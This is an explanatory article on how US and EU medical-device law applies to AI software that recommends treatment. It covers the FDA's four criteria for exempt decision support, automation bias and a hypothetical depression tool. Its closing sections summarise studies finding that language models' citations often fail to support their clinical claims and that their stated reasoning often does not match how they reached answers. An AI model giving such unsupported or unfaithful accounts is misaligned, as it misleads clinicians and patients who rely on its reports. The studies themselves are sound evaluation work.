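# How medical-device law governs AI that recommends treatment: classification, human oversight and therapy chatbots

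## What do medical-device regulators control, and what is decision-support software?

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives patient-specific information or recommendations to help with care decisions. Some of it is legally a medical device, which is a product, including software, that its maker intends to diagnose, treat, prevent or mitigate disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices in the United States. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), sets the rules in Europe. National authorities enforce it, and independent organisations called notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk devices before sale.

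Software that recommends treatment fits device law less neatly than a scalpel does because it usually causes harm indirectly, when a clinician accepts a poor suggestion or a patient acts on one.

### From the interaction alert to the drafted plan

A drug-interaction alert is about the simplest example of decision-support software. When a doctor enters a prescription, the software compares the new drug with the patient's other medicines, allergies and conditions, looks for a match in a reference source such as the drug's FDA-approved labelling, and shows a warning if it finds one. A doctor who doubts the warning can look up the interaction, because the rule is also published outside the software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives several examples, including a notice that a patient with asthma should not receive a non-selective beta-blocker, and a flag for low potassium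 when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin. The document is guidance, which explains how the agency interprets the law but does not bind companies or the FDA.

A treatment plan is harder to check. In another FDA example, software recommends a treatment plan, including possible medications, for a patient diagnosed with cognitive impairment. The software bases the plan on the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age, sex and preferences, and a clinician should review, revise and finalise it. The FDA does not specify what technology produces the plan, but a language model is an obvious candidate.

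A language model is an AI system that generates text in reply to text, using statistical relationships between words that it learned from very large collections of writing. It typically draws each next word from a range of probable ones, so the same request can produce different replies. A small change in phrasing can also produce a different recommendation.

*Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion paper by FDA staff for an advisory committee, includes the example of a program that is meant to summarise a patient's visit but may instead produce a diagnosis that nobody raised during the visit. Such invented content is usually called a hallucination. A plan drafted by a language model is not based on a written rule, so a clinician who doubts it has to judge it on its merits, or ask for its sources and check those.

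### Product law and practice law

Device law governs products and their makers, while licensing law governs clinicians. Under licensing law, a US state or a European country admits people to practice, disciplines them and defines what they may do. The FDA uses licensing to define a clinician, or "health care professional", in its decision-support guidance. The term covers anyone whom a state, territory or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to administer health care, including physicians, nurses, psychologists and clinical social workers. It therefore includes a licensed therapist but not an unlicensed wellness coach.

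The FDA does not always treat clinicians who make their own software as manufacturers. Its *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) gives the example of a hypothetical Dr. XYZ, who builds an app that records a patient's heart trace through a smartphone. The FDA does not regard Dr. XYZ as a manufacturer if the doctor gives the app only to patients, or lets colleagues in the same group practice give it to theirs. If Dr. XYZ promotes the app to physicians generally, the doctor takes on a manufacturer's duties. It is less clear whether a psychologist who built a therapy chatbot for their own patients would be treated the same way, because the underlying exemption is for practitioners licensed by law to prescribe or administer drugs or devices.

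The manufacturer of commercial software is normally the company that sets the specifications, even if a hired developer writes the code. It is also responsible for components it buys from other firms. Companies that sell health software often build on another firm's language model. They may know little about the model's training data, and that firm may change the model. The FDA holds that a device maker using off-the-shelf software remains responsible for the device even though it doesn't control the component, and in 2024 the agency compared language models to such software.

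The FDA Law Blog's *Proposed Changes to the Device Intended Use Regulation* (2017), a legal commentary, describes device safety as a shared responsibility of the agency and the medical profession. This limits what a product rule can achieve, because the FDA can press a company to disclose the studies behind a recommendation but has little control over whether a psychiatrist reads them.

### Intended use

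Whether a product is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker says or shows it is for. This is called its intended use, or in EU terms its intended purpose. The FDA gives the example of an app that operates an LED light. The app is not a medical device if the company offers it for lighting up objects in general. But if the company promotes the same app as a light for doctors examining patients, its intended use resembles that of an ophthalmoscope, the instrument for looking into the eye, and device law can apply.

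The Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) defines a product's intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for its labelling. Regulators can infer that intent from label claims, advertising, a sales representative's remarks, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. A disclaimer in small print therefore does not necessarily determine the intended use if all the other evidence contradicts it.

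A device does not acquire a new intended use merely because its maker knows that clinicians use it in ways the maker never proposed. The regulation's earlier wording, replaced in August 2021, required a maker who knew of such uses to provide labelling for them. The current wording protects makers only if the FDA has authorised the device or exempted it from premarket notification.

### Risk classes and routes to market

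Once a product counts as a device, its risk class largely determines what the maker must do before selling it.

| Class | Risk | What usually happens before sale |
|---|---|---|
| US I | Lowest | General controls only; most types need no premarket submission |
| US II | Moderate | General and special controls; usually a 510(k), or De Novo for a new type |
| US III | Highest | Premarket approval |
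| EU I | Low | The maker assesses its own product, with exceptions such as sterile or measuring devices |
| EU IIa | Low to medium | Assessment by a notified body |
| EU IIb | Medium to high | Assessment by a notified body |
| EU III | High | Assessment by a notified body |

The FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* describes about 1,700 generic types of device and says the agency assigns each one a class, so a company finds its product's class by finding its type. A clinical mercury thermometer, for instance, is in class II. General controls apply to every class unless the FDA grants an exemption. They include registering the business, listing the product, following good manufacturing practice, labelling the product properly and reporting adverse events. Special controls are further requirements for particular types of class II device. The FDA's *Regulatory Controls* gives performance standards,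 patient registries, special labelling and surveillance after sale as examples.

There are three main routes to the US market, which the agency explains in the FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device*:

- **510(k).** The company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, the predicate. The comparison covers intended use and technology, with performance testing where needed. The route takes its name from a section of the statute, and it does not always require a clinical study.
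- **De Novo.** This is for a new type of device with no predicate, where general controls, alone or with special controls, are enough to give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective.
- **Premarket approval (PMA).** For class III, the company must supply valid scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness for the intended use. The FDA calls this its most stringent type of submission.

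De Novo exists because the law automatically puts any device of a type that nobody marketed before 1976 into class III, however harmless it may be. A successful De Novo request moves the device down to class I or II, and later products can then cite it as their predicate. Software built on a language model may often need a De Novo request. The FDA thought it likely that such a product would raise different questions of safety and effectiveness from an older non-generative device, even if both had the same intended use. A product that raises different questions cannot be found substantially equivalent to the older device.

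The EU classifies devices by rules rather than by a catalogue of types. Under Article 51, in the MDR chapter *Classification and Conformity Assessment* (2017), a device's class depends on its intended purpose and inherent risks, and the maker determines it by applying the rules in an annex. Rule 11 covers most decision-support software. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), which led to the MDR, gives examples from the earlier law: sticking plasters and corrective glasses in class I, tracheal tubes in class IIa, and X-ray machines in class IIb. EU and US class numbers do not correspond, so a US class II device may fall into any of several EU classes.

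Europe has no counterpart to the FDA that authorises devices one by one. An EU member state designates each notified body, and a maker may choose any that is competent for its type of product. According to Team-NB (2025), an association of notified bodies, every device in classes IIa, IIb and III needs a notified body's assessment. The assessment usually starts with an audit of the maker's quality management system. Depending on the device, it also covers the technical documentation. EUPATI's *Notified Bodies and Conformity assessment* explains that this can include files on risk management, software and usability, as well as the clinical evaluation. If the maker and the notified body disagree about the class, the authority of the member state where the maker is based decides.

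### Enforcement discretion

A product can legally be a device and still face none of these requirements, because the FDA uses enforcement discretion to choose not to enforce them on devices it considers low-risk. The company then does not have to submit a premarket application or register and list its software. One of the FDA's published examples is an app that offers a "Skill of the Day" to help people with diagnosed depression, anxiety or other psychiatric conditions keep up their coping skills. The FDA describes such policies as what it intends "at this time", and it can change them without any change in the statute.

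Another product on the same list is a checker that lets users look up whether the literature reports an interaction between a given herb and drug. In 2024 the FDA asked what would happen if a company rebuilt it with generative AI for the same use. Without sufficient control, the new version could direct a patient to a different combination of herb and drug, which is treatment advice, or report an interaction that does not exist. Its label and advertising would stay the same. A test based on the maker's stated purpose works best when the maker also fixes what the software can output, which the maker of a language model can only partly do.

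### Automation bias and human oversight

Much of the law on decision support relies on human oversight, meaning arrangements that let a person understand, check, override or stop a system. Examples include an "approve" button and a screen that shows the studies a recommendation is based on.

The FDA defines automation bias as people's propensity "to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system". The bias leads clinicians to make errors of commission, in which they follow bad advice, as when a therapist approves a drafted plan that is wrong for the patient. It also leads to errors of omission, in which they fail to act because no prompt appeared, as when a doctor misses a dangerous drug interaction that the software didn't flag. The FDA adds that the bias grows when a decision is urgent, because there is less time to consider anything else.

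In 2016 the US Congress excluded some decision-support software for clinicians from the definition of a medical device. To be excluded, software must meet four criteria, one of which is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA does not review excluded software before sale, so catching a bad recommendation depends more on the clinician's own check.

### A depression-care tool in four versions

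Suppose a company develops software for treating depression and considers selling it in four versions. Versions A and B go to a professional, who decides what reaches the patient. In versions C and D, the user talks to the software directly.

- **Version A** gives a psychiatrist a ranked list of treatments. It takes the patient's diagnosis, age and earlier treatments from the medical record and puts the options in order, drugs and psychotherapies alike. The psychiatrist picks one, or none. It need not contain a language model.
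- **Version B** drafts a treatment plan for a therapist to approve. A language model turns the therapist's notes and the patient's questionnaire scores into a written plan with goals, techniques and a schedule of sessions. The therapist can rewrite it, or can approve it unread.
- **Version C** is a chatbot that delivers therapy to a patient with a diagnosis of depression. A language model writes each reply, and no clinician sees it before the patient does. The company presents the product as a treatment for depression.
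- **Version D** is the same chatbot, down to the code, which the company sells to the general public as support for everyday stress. Its advertising does not mention depression, though some of the people who download it will have it.

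## When does US law treat software that recommends treatment as a medical device?

In the United States, software that a company sells for treating a disease is a medical device unless an exclusion applies. The main exclusion for software that recommends treatment comes from the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December 2016. It added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the statute that governs medical devices. Under that section, decision-support software falls outside the device definition if it meets all four of these criteria:

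1. The maker does not intend the software to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements.
2. The maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
3. The maker intends it to give a health care professional recommendations, or support for them, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
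4. The maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for the recommendations independently, and not to rely primarily on them.

The FDA uses the term "Non-Device CDS" for software that meets all four criteria. It applies the test to each function separately, so one product can contain both device and non-device functions. Congress also allowed the Secretary of Health and Human Services to bring an excluded function back under device law on finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The Secretary must give notice and a period for comment before issuing a final order.

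The FDA issued its first final guidance on the criteria on 28 September 2022, after two drafts. The statute did not change, but the FDA replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026, then corrected and reissued the new version on 29 January.

### Images, signals and patterns

Criterion 1 concerns the software's inputs. The FDA counts scans and X-rays as medical images, as well as any ordinary picture that software analyses for a medical purpose. A signal typically comes from a laboratory instrument or a sensor that measures something about the body for a medical purpose. A pattern is a set of repeated or sequential measurements of a signal.

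The FDA treats a single blood glucose result from a laboratory as medical information, which non-device software may use. The readings of a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern, so software that checks them every 30 minutes for low blood sugar is a device. Similarly, non-device software may use a clinician's remark on a report that the patient shows signs of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, but software that looks for the irregularity in the heart trace itself is a device.

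Hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings are still a pattern when the software takes them from the patient's medical record. But the FDA accepts software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood tests and suggests several options for intravenous fluids. The agency acknowledges a continuum between single and continuous sampling and sets no cutoff between them. In 2026 it added that separate point-in-time measurements, such as routine vital signs at different appointments, generally do not form a pattern by themselves. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a commentary by two device lawyers (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), considers this more a clarification than a change.

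In mental health care, the criterion matters most for voice and sensor data. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of an online FDA briefing for industry in March 2026, includes a question about software that analyses a short recording of a patient's voice and makes recommendations to a clinician about mental illness. Aneesh Deoras, an FDA official, answered that the software would likely fail criteria 1 and 2, even if a peer-reviewed study had validated its recommendations. By the logic of the heart example, a psychiatrist's written note that a patient speaks slowly should count as medical information, while software that measures speaking speed from a recording processes a signal.

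The statute uses "analyze" both in the criterion that disqualifies software and in the one that describes what qualifying software does. FDLI's *21st Century Cures Act Provides (Some) Clarity on FDA's Regulation of Software*, an early commentary, called the provision's scope "particularly unclear" for this reason. The FDA resolves the problem by distinguishing between types of data, so qualifying software may analyze medical information but not images, signals or patterns.

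### Medical information

In 2022 the FDA read criterion 2 narrowly, limiting information about a patient to the type that clinicians normally discuss with each other, or with patients, when making a decision. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that nobody could tell what clinicians normally discuss. Under the 2026 guidance, common use in conversation is no longer decisive. Other information can qualify if well-understood and accepted sources support its relevance to the patient's care and a reader can understand it in context. These sources include peer-reviewed literature, textbooks and clinical guidelines.

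In one of the FDA's examples, software predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the maker adds data on genetic variants with no established relevance to the prediction, the software becomes a device that the FDA intends to oversee. A depression tool that uses diagnosis and past treatment meets this requirement, but one that also uses the patient's typing speed would need accepted evidence that typing speed is relevant, and it might also fail criterion 1.

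Criterion 2 is harder to apply to a language model, whose recommendations may draw on any of the text it learned from. In another example, the FDA says it will oversee software that bases a specific diagnosis on information that no one can verify as coming from accepted sources. The law firm Covington notes that the agency does not address tools that rely on new kinds of data, proprietary algorithms or emerging evidence.

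The FDA's 2026 guidance contains little on AI, but it lists "AI/ML techniques" (artificial intelligence and machine learning) among the methods that a developer might summarise for clinicians under criterion 4. The use of AI therefore does not by itself make software a device. Covington is mistaken in describing the guidance as silent on AI, as are Gonzalez and Newberger.

### Recommendations to a clinician

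Most of the argument has been about criterion 3. The FDA interprets it as covering software that gives a clinician information and options to inform a decision, without replacing or directing the clinician's judgment. Software that lists treatments meets the criterion, even if it ranks them by priority. One example takes a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation from the patient's report and ranks the treatment options. Software that gives "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" does not meet the criterion.

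In its 2019 draft guidance, the FDA used a different test, which asked whether software "drives" clinical management or merely "informs" it. It took this distinction from an international forum of device regulators. The FDA dropped the test in its final guidance, as Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) describes. It said it preferred lists to single outputs because of automation bias. According to the 2022 text, reproduced in JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, a user who sees a single output is more likely to accept it without considering other information.

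The table compares the 2022 guidance with the 2026 version on the points in dispute.

| Subject | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated measurements | A continuum between single and continuous sampling | The same, but separate point-in-time readings are generally not a pattern |
| Information about the patient | What clinicians normally discuss | Also other information, if accepted sources support its relevance |
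| One recommendation instead of a list | Fails criterion 3 | Still fails, but the FDA does not enforce device law if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Risk score for a disease | Fails criterion 3 | The FDA deleted this statement and gives some risk scores enforcement discretion |
| Time-critical decisions | Fails criterion 3 | Mainly a matter for criterion 4 |

### When only one option is appropriate

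Covington explains that under the 2022 position, developers seemed to need to list several options for every situation, even when good practice offered only one. A company could stay outside device law by adding inferior treatments to the screen, which would do little to help the clinician.

The FDA's solution in 2026 was a new policy of enforcement discretion. It applies if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. The FDA illustrates it with examples, and pairs each with a similar product that it would still oversee:

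- **A treatment plan for cognitive impairment.** The software drafts the plan from the patient's details and preferences, and a clinician should revise and finalise it. If the software also analyses PET scans, the FDA will oversee it.
- **An antibiotic.** The software recommends a specific FDA-approved drug on the basis of symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If it also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose bacterial infections, the FDA will oversee it.
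- **A care pathway for chronic low back pain.** The software assigns each patient to one pathway, such as conservative management or referral to a spine specialist. If it does this for acute pain after an injury, where the patient may need immediate care, the FDA will oversee it.

It is doubtful whether the first two examples meet the FDA's own condition that only one option be appropriate. The plan for cognitive impairment takes account of the patient's preferences, which would make little difference if only one plan were appropriate. The instruction to revise the plan also suggests that a clinician could reasonably choose something else. Symptoms and treatment history narrow the choice of antibiotic, but more than one approved drug can often treat the same infection. Even if one plan or drug is usually the best once the software has considered everything about the patient, others may still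 be appropriate.

At the March briefing, Deoras said of both examples that the FDA would exercise discretion "assuming" the software met the other criteria and had one clinically appropriate output. On that account, the examples show only that a plan for cognitive impairment would qualify if no other plan were appropriate, not that such a plan normally qualifies. Deoras described the back-pain software as having one appropriate output, without presenting this as an assumption.

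The FDA's answer on risk scores suggests a looser condition. Deoras said that discretion covers a single risk score "where providing a single risk score is clinically appropriate". Software can meet this condition if one output is a sensible way to present the result, even when the clinician has more than one course of action. A risk score could hardly meet a requirement that there be only one course of action, since it is not a treatment option.

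A developer can therefore read the policy strictly or loosely. The strict reading limits enforcement discretion to cases in which no other treatment would be appropriate, while the loose reading extends it to software for which a single answer is a suitable format. The policy's wording favours the strict reading, but several of the examples make more sense under the loose one. Covington and the National Law Review both note that the FDA does not explain how to judge whether an option is the only appropriate one.

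The difference matters for version B of the depression tool, which drafts a plan for a therapist to approve. Version B closely resembles the plan for cognitive impairment, but therapists can often treat depression in more than one reasonable way, so on the strict reading a single drafted plan gets no enforcement discretion and remains subject to enforcement as a device. The company could reduce the risk by having the model draft two or three alternative plans, which would make the output a list of options. It could also let the software offer a single plan only when the alternatives are clearly unsuitable. The FDA describes a similar diagnostic tool that gives several possible diagnoses, or just one when the others are highly improbable. Either design would still have to satisfy criterion 4.

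### Recommendations to patients

Criterion 3 covers only recommendations to a health care professional. The FDA concludes that software that makes such recommendations to patients or their caregivers is a device. Its example is a program that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from meals, blood glucose and planned exercise. The program would be a device even if the calculation were simple and clearly explained, because its user is a patient rather than a health care professional.

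The rest of the exclusion also depends on the user being a professional. Congress left the software outside device law on the understanding that a professional could examine the basis for a recommendation and decide independently. Most patients lack the training to weigh a clinical study against their own history, and they may act on a recommendation before anyone else sees it.

The same treatment-ranking software can therefore be non-device software when its user is a psychiatrist and a device when its user is the patient. Neither Version C, the therapy chatbot, nor Version D can use this exclusion. Version D avoids device regulation only if being sold as stress support brings it under the separate policy for general wellness products.

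Even when patient software counts as a device, the FDA may choose not to enforce device requirements under other policies, as with the coping-skills app for people with diagnosed psychiatric conditions. But those policies are narrower than developers had hoped. According to Covington, the FDA's earlier drafts proposed such discretion for some consumer decision support, but the agency left this out of its final guidance in 2022 and did not restore it in 2026.

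### Version A under the first three criteria

Version A, the psychiatrist's ranked list, appears to meet the first three criteria:

- **Criterion 1.** It takes facts from the medical record and analyses no image, signal or pattern.
- **Criterion 2.** Diagnosis, age and treatment history are ordinary medical information. The material behind the ranking must also qualify, which published trials and practice guidelines would.
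- **Criterion 3.** The user is a clinician, and the output is a prioritised list of options.

The FDA discusses almost the same product, software that ranks "FDA-authorized depression treatment options" for a clinician by analysing the outcomes reported in a database of clinical studies. The agency classes it as a device only because it fails criterion 4, since the clinician cannot see the full studies or tell which of them best match the patient. The FDA tells readers to assume that an example satisfies any criterion it does not mention, so this software meets the first three criteria.

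One difference is that Version A ranks psychotherapies alongside drugs, and the FDA does not authorise talking therapy as such. This probably doesn't matter, because the statute refers to treatment in general and the agency accepts a heart failure tool that lists lifestyle changes next to drugs and surgery.

Small changes to the product could matter more. If the company added an analysis of the patient's voice, the software would probably fail criteria 1 and 2. If the software showed the psychiatrist only the top treatment, it would fail criterion 3 and need enforcement discretion, which is hard to justify for a condition with several accepted treatments. If the software also sent the list to the patient, that function would be a device.

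### The dispute over the FDA's reading

The CDS Coalition, whose members include software developers, health care providers, insurers and patient groups, petitioned the FDA in February 2023 to withdraw the 2022 guidance. In its summary of the petition, reproduced in Fox's *CDS Coalition requests FDA rescind final decision support guidance*, the coalition accused the agency of disregarding the plain language of the Cures Act. It wanted the FDA to state that non-device software can recommend a single diagnosis or treatment pathway. It also argued that the FDA's own record showed no public health problem to solve, and that the agency was intruding on the practice of medicine, which the states regulate.

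The coalition also objected to the FDA's procedure. Congress had provided a way to regulate excluded software that proved dangerous, through an order with public comment. The coalition called the guidance an "end run around" the Act, according to RAPS's *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*. In the Senate HELP Committee's *Letter to FDA on Clinical Decision Support* (2024), Senator Bill Cassidy similarly objected that the FDA had expanded its authority without identifying likely harm. He also asked what evidence the agency had reviewed on automation bias.

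The FDA rejected the petition on 17 January 2025, in a reply summarised in Ropes & Gray's *The Biden Administration's Swan Song on Digital Health* (2025). The agency argued that Congress's use of the plural "recommendations" supports the requirement for more than one option. It answered the charge that it was holding back innovation by saying that "innovation is meaningless" without assurance that new devices are safe and effective. On the same day it denied a second petition, which BioWorld's *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal* attributes to Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida. Evans argued that the guidance raised free-speech problems under the First Amendment. The FDA replied that the software's outputs are not protected speech, and that the guidance would be lawful even if they were.

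The FDA's argument from the plural "recommendations" is not very strong, because software that gives one recommendation for each of a thousand patients also provides "recommendations". The FDA can point to criterion 4, which also uses the plural when referring to a decision about "an individual patient", but that wording fits either reading. The charge that the FDA bypassed the special-order process depends on the same question. That process is for software that meets the four criteria, so the FDA didn't need it if single-output software never met them. The agency's practical argument about automation bias is better but thinly supported. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* notes that the FDA still cites only one article for this concern, published in 2004 by an aeronautics institute.

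In 2026 the critics got much of what they wanted in practice, but the FDA did not adopt their reading of the law. Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things*, from the law firm that prepared the coalition's petition, notes that the agency loosened some of the positions it had defended a year earlier. Under the guidance, software that gives a single recommendation still fails criterion 3 and is still a device, although the FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements. The guidance therefore does not support Cooley's view that such software can be non-device CDS.

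The opposite objection is that the FDA has now loosened its control too far. Gonzalez and Newberger find it unusual for the agency to make changes this large without seeking public comment. They accept that it had been too cautious about low-risk software, but question whether it has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since poorly validated risk scores and diagnoses can harm patients. Goodman and Morgan (2026) warn in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* that many generative AI tools that probably needed FDA sign-off before could now reach clinics without it.

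Defenders of the change can reply that it is modest. The four criteria are the same, and Covington sees no "fundamental deregulatory shift". Anyone can comment on the guidance at any time, although the FDA may not act on comments until its next revision. Goodman and Morgan's warning is most persuasive for clinicians' tools that produce one diagnosis or one plan, because those are what the single-option policy covers. It is less persuasive for the autonomous chatbots that also worry them, because the policy does not cover software that advises patients directly.

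The complaint about procedure is harder to answer, and both sides have made it. The coalition said in 2023 that the FDA had not given the public an adequate chance to comment on the final guidance, and the agency didn't seek comment before the 2026 revision either. The lack of public comment also makes the new policy less secure for the companies that benefit from it. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) advises them to consider how far they can rely on enforcement discretion, a policy that may not outlast an administration. A company selling version A can rely on the statute if its software also meets criterion 4, but one selling version B with a single drafted plan would depend on the FDA continuing not to enforce.

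## What must a clinician be able to check for the software to escape FDA review?

Criterion 4, independent review, decides whether version A, the psychiatrist's ranked list, is a device, and it is mostly a test of disclosure. The statute does not define the "basis" that a clinician must be able to review, or list what the maker has to show. The FDA fills this gap with four recommendations:

1. State what the software is for, which professionals should use it, and for which patients.
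2. Identify the medical information that the software needs, why it is relevant, how to obtain it and how good the data must be.
3. Describe in plain language how the developer built and tested the algorithm. This covers the general method (an expert panel, say, or a statistical model), the data behind it and the results of the validation studies. Clinicians should be able to tell whether the data represent their own patients, and whether the developer tested the software on separate data from those used to build it.
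4. Show the relevant facts about the individual patient with the output, along with any input that was missing, corrupted or unexpected.

The first three can appear in the labelling, which a clinician may read only once, if at all, but the fourth must appear with each recommendation. The FDA also wants clinicians to see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's details to the criteria in a guideline. It expects an adequate explanation even if the software is complex or proprietary. In 2026 it added a warning against overloading clinicians with information and advised makers to put the information most relevant to the decision first.

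A company may take a different approach if clinicians can still independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. It may also need to test its design on users. Deoras said at the FDA's March briefing that the agency recommends no particular usability test, but may ask for test results if it questions whether the software meets the criterion.

Criterion 4 sets no minimum accuracy. Software with mediocre validation results could meet it by reporting them clearly, but even a very accurate tool is a device if clinicians can't review the basis for its recommendations.

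### Time-critical decisions

Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails criterion 4 no matter how much it discloses, because the FDA thinks a clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. The agency also expects automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, to be stronger when a decision is urgent. A clinician in a hurry is therefore likely to rely primarily on the software, and the statute exempts software only if its maker does not intend that reliance.

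An alarm for stroke or sepsis fails for this reason, as does software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours. The FDA does not intend to enforce device law on a similar tool that predicts events without that short time frame. But there is no fixed cutoff. Deoras said at the FDA briefing that some tools that predict harm within 24 hours may pass, and that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device. An alert can also qualify if it leaves the clinician enough time to consider its basis.

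Cooley objects that physicians make critical, time-sensitive decisions throughout their practice. They do, but that doesn't show they can check software at the same time. A stronger objection is that the time a check takes depends on what is being checked. A doctor can look up a drug interaction quickly, but a risk score that combines dozens of variables may be hard to assess even without time pressure.

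Choosing a treatment for depression is rarely urgent in this sense, because a psychiatrist usually has time to read a study before deciding. A warning of an imminent suicide attempt would be urgent, so a function that gave one would probably not escape FDA review, even if the rest of the product did.

### The depression tool that fails

In the FDA's depression example, the software that ranks treatments from the results of clinical studies fails only criterion 4, even though its maker has done much of what the agency recommends and the clinician has the time and training to assess the studies. The software in the FDA's chemotherapy example works in almost the same way but passes because the clinician can see more information.

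| What the clinician can see | Depression tool (device) | Chemotherapy tool (not a device) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use, users and patients | Yes | Yes |
| Information taken from the record | Yes | Yes |
| Full reports of the studies | No | Yes, with a summary of each study's strength |
| Studies that best match the patient | No | Yes |
| Warnings and contraindications | No | Yes, from the current drug labelling |

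Without these disclosures, a psychiatrist who sees one drug ranked above another cannot tell whether the ranking comes from trials in people like the patient. The trials might have enrolled only younger adults, or excluded anyone with the patient's heart condition.

The company could take the depression tool out of device law without changing its ranking algorithm. It would have to provide the full reports, point out the studies that most closely match the patient and display the warnings. To match the chemotherapy tool completely, it would also explain how it selected the studies and why it ranked the treatments in that order.

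The FDA is not quite consistent about the reports. It accepts that the chemotherapy tool "clearly identified" them, but faults the depression tool for not making them available. Many journals charge for access, so a company that supplies only references takes a risk.

The software in the agency's kidney-disease example escapes review in a different way. It applies practice guidelines to list treatments for end-stage renal disease. It identifies the guidelines, describes how the patient's details match their criteria, and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record. The clinician does not need the software to provide every trial report, because the guidelines contain enough information about the studies behind them.

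### Version A

Version A could use either route, and guidelines look easier. Suppose a patient has already taken two antidepressants without success. The screen could show the guideline and its date, the passage on what to try after two failures, and the two drugs listed in the patient's record. If the record omitted the second drug's dose, the software would flag this, because the patient may never have had an adequate trial of that drug. Psychotherapies have no FDA-approved drug labelling, so the company would have to take any cautions about them from guidelines or studies.

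With those disclosures version A meets all four criteria, and the company can sell it without FDA review. The position would be less comfortable if the company replaced the guidelines with a ranking that an algorithm had learned from patient records. The FDA describes software of this type that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and tells clinicians so. It fails criterion 4 for three reasons:

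- The maker does not adequately disclose which information the software uses.
- Clinicians cannot find out whether the development and validation data were independent, or how the cases varied by site, breast density and ethnicity.
- Nothing shows them which variables most influenced the recommendation.

### What counts as the basis of a language model's plan?

Version B, the drafted plan, must meet criterion 4 whether it offers one plan or several. Deoras said at the FDA briefing that software with a language model "may meet this criterion" if it sufficiently enables independent review. He pointed to the recommendations in the guidance but did not otherwise explain how a company could show this.

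"Basis" can mean either the evidence that supports a recommendation or the process that produced it. In the kidney tool these are the same, because the program applies a guideline and then displays it. But a language model can draft a plan from statistical patterns in its training text and cite a guideline that had no part in producing it. A therapist can check the plan against that guideline but learns little about how the software arrived at the plan.

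### Do the citations support the plan?

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the user's situation. It argues that an ordinary list of citations often shows only that the sources exist, and not always reliably. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* reports that when GPT-5 was tested on a specialty training exam, about 62% of its citations to journal articles and only 36% of its citations to books were fully verifiable.

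Developers can reduce invented sources through retrieval, in which the software finds relevant documents and passes them to the model with the question. The documents may still not support the model's answer. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on fourteen models under favourable conditions. It used 222 synthetic questions that could be answered from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Each model received the relevant sections and was told to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. A program checked the wording of the quotations, and another language model judged whether they supported the claims. The judging model's verdicts agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 70.

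Eleven of the models attached genuine quotations to more than 90% of their claims. But the quotations fully supported only 78.3% of claims for GPT-5 mini (the best performer), 75.6% for GPT-5.4 and 37.1% for Claude Opus 5. When a quotation did not fully support a claim, it usually supported part of it. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the passage it quoted mentioned aspirin without mentioning the week.

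Much of the missing evidence was in the sections the models had received. When Zhang and colleagues searched those sections for better quotations, the share of supported claims for Claude Opus 5 rose to 85.1%. Telling the models to support every point also helped most of them. A developer can therefore fix some of these gaps, but a fully supported claim may still be wrong if the guideline is out of date.

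Results from other settings are no better:

- Zhang and colleagues cite SourceCheckup, a 2025 audit of the web sources that language models gave for medical answers, which found that half or more of the responses lacked full support.
- *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used an automated checker on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results. Of 12,175 medical statements with citations that it could check, the cited pages supported 47.1%.
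- Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to judge the citations of a dermatology assistant. They rated 60.6% of the individual sources as supportive.

Google's summaries are for the general public, so they are weak evidence about a product with a curated library. But a therapist using version B could not safely assume that a citation supports the sentence next to it.

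### Do the explanations match the process?

A company might instead have the model explain its reasoning. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. Researchers usually cannot observe that process directly, so many change the input and see whether the output changes.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which are in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Newer models have since replaced all three. Each model listed its reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question that each step relied on. The researchers then blanked out the words behind one step at a time, and this changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps.

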